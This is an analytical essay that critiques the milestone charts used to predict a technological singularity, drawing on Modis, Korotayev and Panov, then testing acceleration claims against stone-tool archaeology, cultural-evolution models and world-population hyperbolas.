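Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, tried to measure how fast complexity has grown since the Big Bang. He began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. After critics objected that the choice could be biased, he gathered twelve lists by other people and added one of his own. The twelve lists include the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which maps the history of the universe onto a single year, timelines from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, and a list by the biochemist and Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. The thirteen lists contain 302 dates in total.

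He sorted the dates into time buckets, using wider buckets for older dates, and set the widths so that each bucket held one cluster. The peaks of the clusters gave him 28 "canonical" milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet.

Since nobody has a practical way to measure complexity, he derived it from the dates. He defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all the milestones are equally important. If I is that common importance and ΔT_i is the gap after milestone i, the complexity that the milestone adds is

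ΔC_i = I/ΔT_i

So "complexity" here is the inverse of the gap before the next milestone. Oddly, this makes an event's complexity depend on what came after it. Nobody could say how much complexity the Internet had added until another milestone followed.

Modis defends the assumption that the events are equally important by saying that he kept only the top ones, which are "by definition" comparable. But top events can still differ greatly in importance, just as the fortunes of the richest people in a country differ far more than those of ordinary households.

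He then fitted two curves to the complexity values, an exponential and the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic curve. Both use each milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date. In the exponential fit, each milestone adds 2.13 times as much complexity as the one before, so the gap between milestones shrinks by a factor of 2.13 each time. The logistic fit is nearly the same until the last few milestones but peaks around 1990. He preferred the logistic fit, with a confidence level of 70 percent against 30 percent for the exponential.

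Both fits are acceptable by that standard, and most of the difference between them comes from the recent end. The last gap on the list, from the mid-century cluster of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy to the Internet, was 45 years. The exponential gives about 29 years and the logistic curve gives 42. The data are also thinnest there. Modis says that Sagan's was the only one of the twelve outside lists to deal with the twentieth century, so he relied on his own list for that period. Where a cluster had only one entry, he gave it the average error of the others. The preference for an S-curve over endless acceleration therefore rests on a handful of dates that he chose himself.

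The sources disagree widely about earlier milestones. One list dates the control of fire to 230,000 years ago and another to 1.3 million years ago. Writing is dated to either 5,000 or 40,000 years ago, and anatomically modern humans to either 15,000 or about 100,000 years ago. Modis also supplied many of the exact dates himself, including those for the lists of Sagan, Boyer and the museum.

### A hyperbola with an end date

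Korotayev worked with a 27-milestone version of the list, which Modis published in 2003 and Kurzweil charted in his book. He turned each gap into a rate by dividing one year by it, a step he took from the physicist Alexander Panov, and then searched for the end date that gave the closest fit to a power law. The best one was 2029. If x is the number of years before 2029, the number of milestones per year is

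y = 2.054/x^1.003

with an R² of 0.9989. (R² is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit.) The exponent is so close to 1 that one can drop it and write y = 2.054/(2029 − t), where t is the year. In other words, each gap is slightly less than half of the time left until 2029.

This is a hyperbola. In round figures, the formula gives one milestone per billion years two billion years ago and one per 100 million years 200 million years ago, so the rate took 1.8 billion years to rise tenfold. It gives one per millennium around 29 CE and one per century around 1829, so this tenfold rise took 1,800 years. On an exponential curve, both rises would take the same time. A double exponential that fits the last few centuries is too flat before them.

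The "exponential" that Modis fitted agrees with the hyperbola because he counted in milestones rather than years. Gaps between milestones that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite total. In his forecast, the gaps were 13.4 years, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on. Modis noted that all future milestones would then arrive within 26 years, and he took this as an argument for the logistic curve. Korotayev finds it puzzling that Kurzweil did not notice the resemblance between the hyperbola y = 1/x and the countdown chart, which he printed only a few pages apart.

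Panov had compiled his own list of 20 "phase transitions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc. Applied to this list, the same method gives y = 1.886/x^1.01, with an end date of 2027 and an R² of 0.9991. The two results were close enough to persuade Korotayev that a single law has governed evolution on Earth for four billion years, although he does not expect anything to become infinite and thinks the acceleration has already ended. Panov himself, using a different method, had placed the end date of his list in 2004, 23 years earlier.

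### The human part of the lists

More than a third of Modis's milestones concern galaxies, microbes, plants and animals. Kurzweil sees no reason to leave them out, because he regards technology as the continuation of biological evolution. But the date of the first flowering plants is not evidence about tools, and a reader who doubts that one law covers all the milestones will want to see the human ones separately.

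Korotayev draws his curve over the last 400,000 years and again over the last 12,000, and finds that it matches as closely as before, but he does not fit these periods separately. Starting the same list at the first stone tools and keeping the end date of 2029 leaves 15 gaps, which give an exponent of about 1.01 and an R² of about 0.996. The pattern therefore holds with little more than half the points. Several of those points also have nothing to do with technology, including the emergence of *Homo sapiens*, the differentiation of human DNA types, and an entry that combines the invention of zero with the fall of Rome.

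Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, made the same cut himself. His list starts with the domestication of fire, which he now dates to 700,000 years ago, and ends with its fourteenth milestone, AI in 2023. He merged 128 entries into these 14 milestones, and also ran the analysis on only the 56 entries that appear at least twice. The dates from the 56-entry version, which Modis (2026) uses again in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, fit the older series well for the first eleven milestones, from fire to modern physics. Each gap in that stretch is between 44 and 75 percent of the age.

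After that the gaps stop halving. The gap from the industrial revolution to modern physics is 103 years, the next two are 46 years each, and the one from the Internet to AI is 28 years. By Korotayev's formula, that last gap should have been about 17 years. Modis interprets these intervals as the top of a bell-shaped curve, which fits the first thirteen milestones with an R² of 0.980. He expects the next milestone around 2050.

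This reading depends heavily on what counts as the fourteenth milestone. Modis recalls an acquaintance telling him he should have included Facebook. If he had included it and dated it to 2006, when it opened to the general public, the gap after the Internet would have been 11 years instead of 28, and the series would still have been speeding up. His estimate for AI as the fourteenth milestone has also changed. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*, Modis (2023) expected AI to add somewhat less complexity than the Internet and placed it at the start of the decline. In 2025 he expected it to add slightly more. Both values have to come from the curve, because the milestone that would end AI's gap has not happened yet.

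### Extending the line to the present

The original countdown chart stopped about 30 years before the book came out. Kevin Drum, a blogger who thought Kurzweil broadly right about AI, complained in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* that the chart "cheats" by ending there. He extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should now be about a week apart. The writer Kevin Kelly argued in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that any graph of this kind puts the singularity at the moment someone draws it, so if Benjamin Franklin had drawn one in 1800, it would have shown a singularity in 1800.

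In an email printed in Washington Monthly, Kurzweil answered that one should not extrapolate from a log-log plot. He argued that a straight line can be extended only if time is on a linear scale, and only after checking that the technology will not reach a limit. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) called Drum's extrapolation "utterly invalid" and said the charts were meant only to show that acceleration had occurred.

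He is right that a logarithmic scale of years before the present cannot extend into the future, because it goes 100, 10, 1, a tenth, and never reaches zero. But Drum extended the line only to a month that was already over, where anyone could see that it failed. If gaps between milestones are always about half of the milestones' age, that should hold for last month as much as for the Stone Age. So either the line bends before it reaches the present, or the years have to be counted back from some later date, as they are in Korotayev's fit.

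The reply also weakens Kurzweil's argument, because for forecasts he refers readers to a different chart, which shows how long communication technologies from the telephone to the mobile phone took to reach mass use. If that is the chart to extend, the countdown chart, despite its title, provides no support for the date of 2045.

Kelly also objected that nothing real becomes infinite. Kurzweil replied that the singularity metaphor refers to the event horizon around a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can hardly see, where densities are large but not infinite. This answers the objection, but an exponential curve has no horizon or knee, so the date of the singularity depends on which level of computing power someone calls transformative.

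Kelly overstates his case too. If the acceleration is real and heading for 2029, Franklin, counting back from 1800, would have found the latest milestones a century or more apart. His line would then not have stayed straight near its lower end unless he had filled the eighteenth century with events that later lists omit. Kelly's argument therefore assumes that people choose milestones this way.

### Choosing and remembering events

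Before the chart appeared in the book, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier had seen Kurzweil present a series of such curves. In *Postscript Re* (Lanier, 2000), he asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by picking points that fit. Lanier offered two lists of his own. In one, Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and a run of failed Mars missions show space exploration winding down. In the other, the American Revolution, the Civil War, women's suffrage, civil rights and the movements of the 1960s show an acceleration in moral concern that should have reached its singularity around 1969. He didn't believe either extrapolation but thought they were no worse than Kurzweil's.

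Using fifteen lists is a fair answer to the objection that one man chose the milestones, but it doesn't help if everyone chose them in the same way. In 2006 the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber asked whether the pattern reflects how people remember the past, and a simple calculation shows how much memory could contribute to it.

Suppose that something worth recording has happened every seven years throughout prehistory and history, with no acceleration, and that an event's chance of getting onto a list is 10 divided by its age in years. Between 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, about 7,100 such events took place, each with a chance of roughly one in 7,000, so on average one makes the list. Between 50,000 and 25,000 years ago there were half as many events, each with twice the chance, so on average one again makes the list. The same holds for each further halving of the age. A typical list then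 has entries 100,000, 50,000, 25,000 and 12,500 years ago. The gaps after these events are 50,000, 25,000 and 12,500 years and so on, always half the event's age, so the points lie on a line of slope 1 when gap is plotted against age on logarithmic axes.

Turned into rates, these gaps give y = 2/x, where x is the number of years before someone compiled the list. Apart from the end date, this is Korotayev's formula almost to the decimal, and it comes from a world in which nothing sped up. (The rule has to break down for the last ten years, because no chance can exceed 1.)

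Few people would believe the extreme version, in which the Palaeolithic had as many noteworthy inventions per century as today. But fading memory and real acceleration could both contribute. If the true rate of events x years ago varies as 1/x^p and the chance of an event being listed varies as 1/x^q, the list shows only the product, 1/x^(p + q). A slope of 1 means that p and q add up to 1, but it doesn't determine either of them. If both are 1/2, events were about 32 times as frequent 100 years ago as 100,000 years ago, whereas the list taken at face value implies 1,000 times.

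Modis raised the memory objection himself in 2012, when he suggested that there may be no acceleration at all on a large scale, and that fading memory alone "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern". He now reprints that passage and gives two answers to it. The first is that if one selects only a handful of the most important events, their importance should survive the passage of time. The second is that his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for anyone to have forgotten the great ones.

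The first answer assumes what is in dispute. The second works for the forecasts but gives up the claim about the deep past, since the earlier milestones then hardly affect the result. Modis and Boyer set out to list about 25 milestones between the Big Bang and the present. With so few entries, they had to apply a stricter test to a million years of prehistory than to a century of inventions. Several thousand years of experiments with plants and animals became one milestone, the invention of agriculture. Modis also combined recent events. His entry for the middle of the twentieth century contains DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, a world war and Sputnik. Splitting it would have shortened the latest gaps to a few years, and the method has no rule for when to combine events or split them.

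The peak of Modis's curve has also moved later. In the 2002 paper it fell around 1990, and in the 2025 paper it falls between the milestones for the Internet and AI, at about 2015 by interpolation. Each date is some ten years before the paper was published. The peak would be expected to move this way if the lists favor recent events, though real acceleration since 2002 would also move it.

### Why an R² of 0.999 proves little

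Korotayev is struck by how closely the curves fit, but a close fit is to be expected on this kind of plot because both coordinates come from the same dates. The horizontal coordinate is an event's age, and the vertical one is the gap between that event and the next. The gap can never be longer than the age, and it is rarely a tiny fraction of the age unless two entries almost coincide. The points therefore lie in a band just under the line where gap equals age, while the ages differ by a factor of hundreds of millions. Any straight line through such a band will account for nearly all the variation.

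If one draws 27 random dates between ten billion years ago and five years ago, with every power of ten equally likely, and plots them in the same way, R² is typically around 0.97. An even spread over powers of ten is therefore enough to give a good fit. That spread still needs explaining, and either acceleration or memory would produce it. The milestones reach 0.999 because they are more regularly spaced than random dates would be. Modis's buckets, with one cluster in each, encourage regular spacing, and so does an author's sense that a list should not crowd two entries together or leave a long stretch empty.

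R² is also nearly useless for finding the end date. Repeating the regression on the same 27 milestones with an end date of 2000 or 2100 still gives an R² above 0.998. Moving the date from 2029 to 2004 shortens the time left at the invention of agriculture by 0.2 percent, but the time left in 1950 by about a third. The end date therefore depends on the last few entries, which are the most open to choice.

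Korotayev also finds it impressive that all three constants nearly agree for the two lists, but each has an ordinary explanation. The exponent is close to 1 whenever entries are spread evenly over powers of ten. The constant in the numerator, 2.054 or 1.886, measures how finely the author divided the past, and would be larger for a longer list. Two lists compiled within a few years of each other, both ending around the time of writing, will give similar end dates. Panov's date of 2027 also matches the one in a well-known formula for world population, but Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, warns against taking the match too seriously and attributes much of it to coincidence.

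### How independent the lists are

The best reply to these objections is that different people, working separately, found the same pattern. Korotayev admits to many complaints about how Modis and Panov selected, described and dated their milestones, and he began to take their work seriously only when he found almost the same equation in both lists. Modis worked in Geneva from English sources and Panov in Moscow from mostly Russian ones, and they had no sources in common. *Empirical Evidence for a Law of Information Growth* (2001) reports a similar agreement, with the acknowledged major changes in the Earth, life and culture all conforming to one growth model.

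Separate reading lists make copying unlikely, but they are weaker evidence of independent judgement, because the books on them already divided the past in the same way. Panov's transitions follow the standard periods of geology and archaeology almost one by one: Palaeozoic, Mesozoic, Cenozoic, Neogene and Quaternary, then Acheulean, Mousterian, Upper Palaeolithic and Neolithic, then antiquity, the Middle Ages and the modern era. Scholars in Moscow and Geneva use the same scheme. Its periods get shorter towards the present, at least partly because recent layers and documents allow finer distinctions.

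The two lists also agree less than the equations suggest. By Korotayev's own count, only the origin of life has more or less the same name and date on both. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and they match only weakly. If the history of life and technology had a couple of dozen real turning points, two careful people would probably find mostly the same ones. The lists do have similar spacing, but that doesn't show whether both authors tended to give less room to older times or each picked a few events from a stream that really was speeding up, since either would produce it.

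The newer data are even less independent. The entries in the 2025 paper come from Sagan, Boyer, a list that Modis drew up with a colleague, and 25 milestones that ChatGPT supplied and Modis edited. Four scientists, including two Nobel laureates, each added one or two suggestions after seeing his list. ChatGPT learned from existing texts, so its choices probably reflect the same conventional history.

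Checking the thirteen original lists one at a time, as Modis prints them in an appendix, is a better test. Lists that cover one kind of event often show no acceleration. In a list from a symposium on the history of life at the University of California, the entries from the first invertebrates to the first flowering plants are exactly 100 million years apart, from 600 million to 100 million years ago. In a list of early human relatives and ancestors, new species appear about every 300,000 years in the older half and about every 370,000 in the younger. Sagan's calendar has ten entries between the first dynasties and the Renaissance, all some 500 years apart. That spacing comes from the calendar format, since one second of Sagan's year represents about 475 years and he seems to have filled the calendar second by second.

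Modis himself notes that major events in the history of life came at a rather constant rate for almost 800 million years. Much of the slope on the combined chart therefore arises where the lists switch from animals to hominids, then to tools, and then to empires and machines. After each switch, smaller changes count as events.

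## Stone tools and the archaeological record

People made stone tools for more than three million years. Because the tools survive, archaeologists can measure the same property of a single craft across the whole record, instead of comparing hominids, empires and machines. Stone tools also cover the part of Kurzweil's curve with the least other evidence.

### Cutting edge per gram of stone

A toolmaker, or knapper, strikes sharp flakes from a core, which is a lump of flint or similar rock. Good stone is heavy and may lie a day's walk away, so the length of sharp edge the knapper gets from each gram of core matters. This measure of performance, in millimetres per gram, uses the same unit in every period.

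The ratio of cutting edge to weight favours small flakes. Halving every dimension of a flake halves its edge but divides its weight by eight, so the edge per gram quadruples. Knappers could raise the ratio this way only until the flakes became too small to hold or fix to a handle. The ratio also does not account for resharpening, and thick flakes can be resharpened more often than thin ones.

Muller and Clarkson (2016), in *Identifying Major Transitions in the Evolution of Lithic Cutting Edge Production Rates*, tested eight prehistoric knapping methods. Two modern knappers, one with about twenty years of experience and one with a few, worked 44 cores of Texan flint, together weighing 30.4 kilograms. The archaeologists then photographed every flake larger than 2 centimetres and traced its outline by computer, leaving out the blunt parts. The 5,930 flakes had 614 metres of cutting edge in total.

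Smashing a small core on an anvil gave 10.4 millimetres per gram, though those cores weighed less than a fifth as much as the others. Striking a core from any convenient side gave 16.9, and working around the rim of a disc-shaped core gave 17.7. Thin points flaked on both faces yielded 19.4, and the Levallois method, in which the knapper shapes the core to control the form of the next flakes, yielded 21.8. Long, narrow blades gave 22.5 when the knapper struck them off directly, 23.0 with a punch placed between hammer and core, and 25.5 when the knapper pressed them off. (The paper's table has 25.9 for pressed blades, but only 25.5 agrees with the average it reports for the period.)

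No two methods differed significantly from each other. Muller and Clarkson found clear differences only when they grouped the methods by the period in which each first appears:

- 16.1 millimetres per gram for the Oldowan, the earliest widespread toolmaking tradition;
- 21.2 for the Middle Palaeolithic, the time of the Neanderthals and early *Homo sapiens*;
- 24.2 for the Upper Palaeolithic, which began around 45,000 years ago, and later periods.

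The rise to the Middle Palaeolithic was significant, but the later rise was not. The researchers therefore place the major transition in the Middle Palaeolithic, and they warn that the climb looks smooth because the view is so broad.

The amount of cutting edge toolmakers got from a given amount of stone rose by about 50 percent from the first group to the last, over more than two and a half million years. A simple hyperbola that becomes infinite near the present would have risen about 130-fold between 2.6 million and 20,000 years ago.

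### Doubling times between methods

Dating each method by its earliest known use gives a rough doubling time for each step. The table covers five of the methods, with pressed blades dated to about 20,000 years ago. It omits the points worked on both faces because the knappers copied small Middle Palaeolithic points, not the much older handaxes that people made for over a million years.

| Step | Years ago | Edge per gram, all cores | Doubling time | Edge per gram, expert's cores only | Doubling time |
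|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-side cores to disc-shaped cores | 2.6 million to 1.6 million | 16.9 to 17.7 | 15 million years | 12.4 to 18.2 | 1.8 million years |
| Disc-shaped cores to struck blades | 1.6 million to 500,000 | 17.7 to 22.5 | 3.2 million years | 18.2 to 26.1 | 2.1 million years |
| Struck blades to punched blades | 500,000 to 45,000 | 22.5 to 23.0 | 15 million years | 26.1 to 23.0 | None (a fall) |
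| Punched blades to pressed blades | 45,000 to 20,000 | 23.0 to 25.5 | 165,000 years | 23.0 to 25.5 | 165,000 years |

For all cores together, the doubling time falls, returns to where it started and then drops almost a hundredfold. The last drop is doubtful because only the expert could make punched and pressed blades, whereas the less experienced knapper made five of the seven sets of struck blades. When only the expert's cores are counted, struck blades, a method half a million years old, gave slightly more edge than pressed ones. The expert's figures are rough, since there were only two or three cores per method, but neither column shows a doubling time that shortens steadily.

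### When the yield rose in southern Jordan

Replicas show what a method can yield but not what people did with it. For *Delayed increase in stone tool cutting-edge productivity at the Middle-Upper Paleolithic transition* (2024), Kadowaki, Wakano and colleagues measured more than 5,000 excavated pieces from five rock shelters in southern Jordan. The shelters are close together, and their occupants relied on similar sources of chert, a rock much like flint. The eight assemblages, or sets of tools from one site or layer, date from the late Middle Palaeolithic (some 70,000 to 45,000 years ago) to about 15,000 years ago.

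Archaeologists have traditionally begun the Upper Palaeolithic where blades become common, which in Jordan happened about 45,000 years ago. Edge per gram fell at that point, and the two assemblages from this first phase have the lowest values of all eight. The large rise came in the next phase, dated to about 38,000 years ago, when people began making bladelets (blades under 50 millimetres long and 12 wide) and also made their ordinary flakes smaller. Edge per gram rose slightly further over the next 20,000 years or so. Of the 28 possible pairs of assemblages, 21 differ significantly, and all 21 fit this sequence.

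Spent cores and waste add weight without adding cutting edge, so a site with more of them looks less efficient. Differences in waste could explain part of the fall in efficiency but not the rise, because the bladelet makers left more such waste than their predecessors.

The fall probably wasn't a loss of skill. A big, thick blade gives little edge for its weight but can be resharpened many times, which suits people who move camp often and can't count on finding stone. Kadowaki and colleagues therefore warn against using edge per gram as a general measure of technological progress. It can even decline over a long period. *Characterizing the Late Pleistocene MSA Lithic Technology of Sibudu, KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa* reports that at Sibudu, a South African site from the Middle Stone Age, the values are highest in the oldest layers and lowest in the youngest.

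The widest survey of real tools, *Two million years of flaking stone and the evolutionary efficiency* (Režek, Dibble and colleagues, 2018), used more than 19,000 flakes from 81 assemblages and found that people first produced more edge and then varied more in how much they produced. The University of Wollongong's account of the work, *On the cutting-edge of stone-age technology*, adds that later toolkits still included simple flakes like those of much earlier hominins, next to the advanced blades. Neanderthals between 95,000 and 45,000 years ago sometimes made thick, inefficient flakes and then carried and resharpened them for longer. A single curve through the averages would not show this growing range of options, which may be the more important development.

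### The number of steps in toolmaking

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, measured how elaborate toolmaking methods were by breaking each one down into procedural units, the separate steps in making a tool. For example, to compile the dataset described in *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*, they read published accounts of 155 technologies, or sets of technologies, and recorded which of 33 possible procedures each one included.

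*ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (Arizona State University, 2024) compares the number of steps in ancient toolmaking with a baseline for tools made without building on earlier generations' improvements. The researchers estimated the baseline from the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, toolmaking attempts by inexperienced people, and random stone flaking. From 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago, toolmaking took 1 to 6 steps, no more than the baseline. From then until about 600,000 years ago it took 4 to 7, at most slightly above the baseline, and after that 5 to 18.

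Paige and Perreault conclude that by about 600,000 years ago people depended on cumulative culture, the build-up of improvements over generations through social learning. If so, Kurzweil's mechanism started late, since for the first four fifths of the record people had little need to build on earlier improvements, at least in stone.

The highest step counts imply acceleration. With each count placed at the middle of its period, the doubling time falls from about 6 million years for the rise from 6 to 7 steps to about 660,000 years for the rise from 7 to 18. But two growth rates are too few to distinguish a sudden jump from a smooth curve. The highest count also tends to rise with the number of sites studied, and recent sites are more numerous. The lowest count rose only from 1 to 5, so simple methods remained in use here too.

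It is uncertain when cumulative culture began. In *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, his 2022 dissertation, Paige compared 1,197 assemblages and concluded that people relied on cumulative culture by about 2 million years ago. He also looked for a point when technology began to accumulate faster. The best-supported dates fell within the past million years, but he thought dating errors and the surplus of recent sites could have affected this result. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* dates the earliest cumulative culture later, to between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, because some tools from that period are too hard to learn to make just by watching.

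### Long periods without change

The oldest known stone tools come from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya and are about 3.3 million years old, according to *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*. The earliest handaxes appeared some 1.5 million years later, about 1.75 million years ago, whereas Kurzweil's essay puts the gap at tens of thousands of years.

Much of the time in between shows little change. At Namorotukunan in Kenya, people were making Oldowan tools before the Pliocene ended some 2.6 million years ago. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* (Braun, Palcu Rolier and colleagues, 2025) reports that the technology flourished there while the environment changed. At Ewass Oldupa in Tanzania, about two million years ago, toolmakers lived at various times over a span of 235,000 years among fern meadows, woodland, burned ground, lakeside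 palm groves and very dry steppe. *Earliest Olduvai hominins exploited unstable environments ~ 2 million years ago* describes their technology as homogeneous throughout. Kurzweil counts on a changing environment to supply variety, but the tools here hardly varied despite large changes in the environment.

A toolkit that works in both a palm grove and a steppe may not need improving. Oldowan sites became more common over the following million years, so toolmaking spread without improving much.

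New finds can still change the dates of standard milestones by large amounts. In December 2025 a team led by the British Museum reported that people at Barnham in eastern England were making fire about 400,000 years ago. The team found heated clay, flint handaxes cracked by heat and two pieces of pyrite, a mineral that gives off sparks when struck. The oldest evidence of fire-making known before then, from northern France, was about 50,000 years old. People used natural fire much earlier, and milestone lists don't always distinguish using fire from making it. On a countdown chart, this eightfold change in age would move a point from the crowded later Palaeolithic to a much emptier stretch, so the acceleration across this part of the chart would look weaker.

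### Loss, leaps and feedback

Stasis is easier to understand if people can lose technology as well as gain it. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original and a few are better. A larger group makes more attempts, so its best copy is likely to be better. With z as the average skill and N as the number of learners, the change per generation is roughly

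Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α is how far a typical copy falls short and β is how widely the copies vary. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* illustrates the model with α = 0.2, β = 0.05 and 100 learners. Skill then rises by about 0.06 per generation. With 10 learners it falls by about the same amount, and the break-even point is 31.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and whose people later stopped making bone tools and catching fish. He argued that the isolated population was too small to maintain the harder skills. *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information* endorses the argument. Critics, including the anthropologist Dwight Read, argue that hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend more on climate and the risk of going hungry than on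 population size, and that Tasmanians may have dropped tools they no longer needed. As with the heavy blades in Jordan, a simpler or less efficient tool can be a sensible choice. Tasmania alone can't settle the question because isolation, climate and diet changed together there.

Total loss of stone toolmaking seems to have been rare. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap between dated African Oldowan sites large enough to suggest that people ever forgot how to make stone tools. People could still have lost particular techniques, or lost skills in one region but not in others.

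In Henrich's model, skill rises linearly if the population size, N, is constant. If the population grows exponentially, ln N rises linearly and skill grows with the square of time. Skill would grow exponentially only if ln N did too, which would require double exponential population growth. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs* presents a version in which complex skills take more effort to learn, so culture levels off once each generation spends all its effort catching up with the last.

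Oren Kolodny, Nicole Creanza and Marcus Feldman proposed a different model in 2015. In their simulations, a rare and unpredictable leap, such as the first boat, leads to a cluster of related inventions, such as paddles and anchors, and people also combine existing tools into new ones. The number of tools stays level for a long time, jumps after a leap and levels off again as losses balance gains. Their follow-up, *Game-Changing Innovations*, models sudden shifts without a change of climate or a better brain, the causes archaeologists usually propose. The shifts occur because some inventions alter the conditions under which culture evolves. Food production, for instance, allows more people to live in one place. *Greater than the sum of its parts* extends the original model to several populations, where contact between separate groups can also start a burst of invention.

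Magnus Enquist and colleagues, in a paper of 2008, had asked why culture might grow exponentially at all. Their answer was that culture has to make people more creative. Suppose people invent c new items in each generation regardless of what they know, each existing item prompts a further δ, and people forget a share λ of the total x. Then

dx/dt = c + (δ − λ)x

x levels off at c/(λ − δ) if δ is smaller than λ, but soon grows exponentially if δ is larger. For example, if people forget 2 percent of items per generation (λ = 0.02) and each existing item prompts 0.01 new ones (δ = 0.01), culture levels off. If each item prompts 0.03 new ones instead, culture doubles about every 70 generations. A modest change in memory, teaching or contact between groups could therefore end a very long stasis.

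Each of these models is compatible with a period of stasis followed by growth, but none implies steady acceleration since the first tools. In Enquist's model, growth after the threshold has a constant doubling time. In the Kolodny model, growth could be faster. Doubling the number of tools roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so if every pair had a fixed chance of leading to a new tool, growth would be hyperbolic for as long as people kept finding useful combinations. In *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation*, culture saves people time and effort of any kind, which can also produce phases of acceleration. All these models were built to reproduce roughly the stagnation, bursts and decline found in the archaeological record, so their fit to that record does little to help us choose between them.

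### How much a coarse record can hide

*The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compared how fast human technologies and animal bodies change. In both, the measured rate fell as the time between observations grew. Recent records usually have shorter intervals, so recent change looks faster even where the underlying pace is the same.

The effect arises when changes partly cancel out. Suppose the length of a spear point drifts up and down within a range of 10 percent. Two samples ten years apart might show a change of 1 percent a year, while two samples 10,000 years apart can't show more than 0.001 percent a year. If the range has no limit and each change is independent of the last, the measured rate falls with the square root of the interval, so an interval a thousand times longer lowers it about 32-fold. Steady growth gives the same rate at any interval. After allowing for the effect,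 Perreault found that culture evolves faster than animal bodies.

This weakens the evidence from the last row of the table of doubling times. That row covers 25,000 years, while the step from disc-shaped cores to struck blades covers 1.1 million, so the square-root rule alone would make growth look almost seven times as fast in the last row. The measured difference is about 19-fold, and the expert's results had already cast doubt on it. The step counts are affected less because their intervals, 1.35 million and 0.9 million years, are closer in length. The rule would explain a difference of only about 20 percent between them, whereas the growth rate rose ninefold.

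The interval effect also does not alter the total change between two dates. A coarse record may fail to show centuries of invention followed by centuries of forgetting, and Palaeolithic people may have been much more inventive than their tools suggest. But a law under which each stage builds on the one before is about the inventions people kept, and those increased the cutting edge per gram of stone by about 50 percent.

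Wood, plant fibre and hide rarely survive for long, so a net, a sling or a carrying bag could have mattered more than any improvement in stone flakes and left no trace. Archaeologists have found evidence of log structures from the Middle Pleistocene (about 770,000 to 130,000 years ago), but the lack of older ones doesn't prove that nobody built them. Older objects are less likely to survive, so decay exaggerates the acceleration of technological progress, much as fading memory may do in milestone lists.

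Decay can't explain why stone tools stayed simple for so long, because a flake two million years old is often as easy to interpret as one from the last ice age. Oldowan people could still have steadily improved their wooden tools, but they would have had to carve every improvement with the same kind of stone flake for hundreds of thousands of years.

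## World population and output since prehistory

Population, which researchers can try to estimate, reflects all of a society's techniques together, including those that left nothing for archaeologists to find, so researchers don't have to choose a weight for each one. For example, a Palaeolithic net that rotted away may still have increased the population by helping hunters catch more food, so that more of their children survived. The main alternative measure is gross world product, the estimated value of everything the world produces in a year.

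### How technique turns into people

The English economist Thomas Malthus linked technology to population. Where people live near subsistence, a better way of growing food makes them richer at first. Then more children survive, more people share the same land, and income per person falls back to its earlier level, leaving only a larger population. In *WEEK 2*, his notes for a graduate course in economic history, DeLong (2026) writes that throughout the farming era up to 1500, better technology increased the population without improving people's lives.

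Economists estimate early output by multiplying population by output per person. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) starts its series in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people each producing $400 a year in 1990 dollars, for a total of $1.6 billion. Up to about 1800, a series for world output is therefore mostly a population series in different units.

But population grows faster than technology. Let A be the level of technology, N the number of people and s the weight of land in production. If the amount of land is fixed, output is A·N^(1 − s) and income per person is A·N^(−s). If income always returns to the same level, N must be proportional to A^(1/s). Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, suggests about one third as a generous value for s, so a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 3 percent more people. In his data, world population grew about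 7,200-fold between one million BCE and 1800. Technology would have improved only 19-fold if s is one third, or 500-fold if s is 0.7, a value that other economists derived from English wages. Kremer acknowledges that some of the growth came from people settling new continents, all of which this simple formula counts as better technology.

Population can also change when technology does not. Plagues halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, but *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates that productivity hardly changed. It also finds that the population took more than a century to recover half of its loss from a plague. Someone with only the population figures could mistake the decline for a collapse of technology and the recovery for a burst of invention.

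### An equation that ends in November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Animals in a limited space usually multiply more slowly as they become crowded, because they compete for food. The three engineers reasoned that people can communicate and join forces against nature, so their growth rate might rise with their numbers instead. They fitted the curve

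N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly a simple hyperbola. It becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe in the infinite population and used the equation to get attention. He and his colleagues wanted people to have smaller families.

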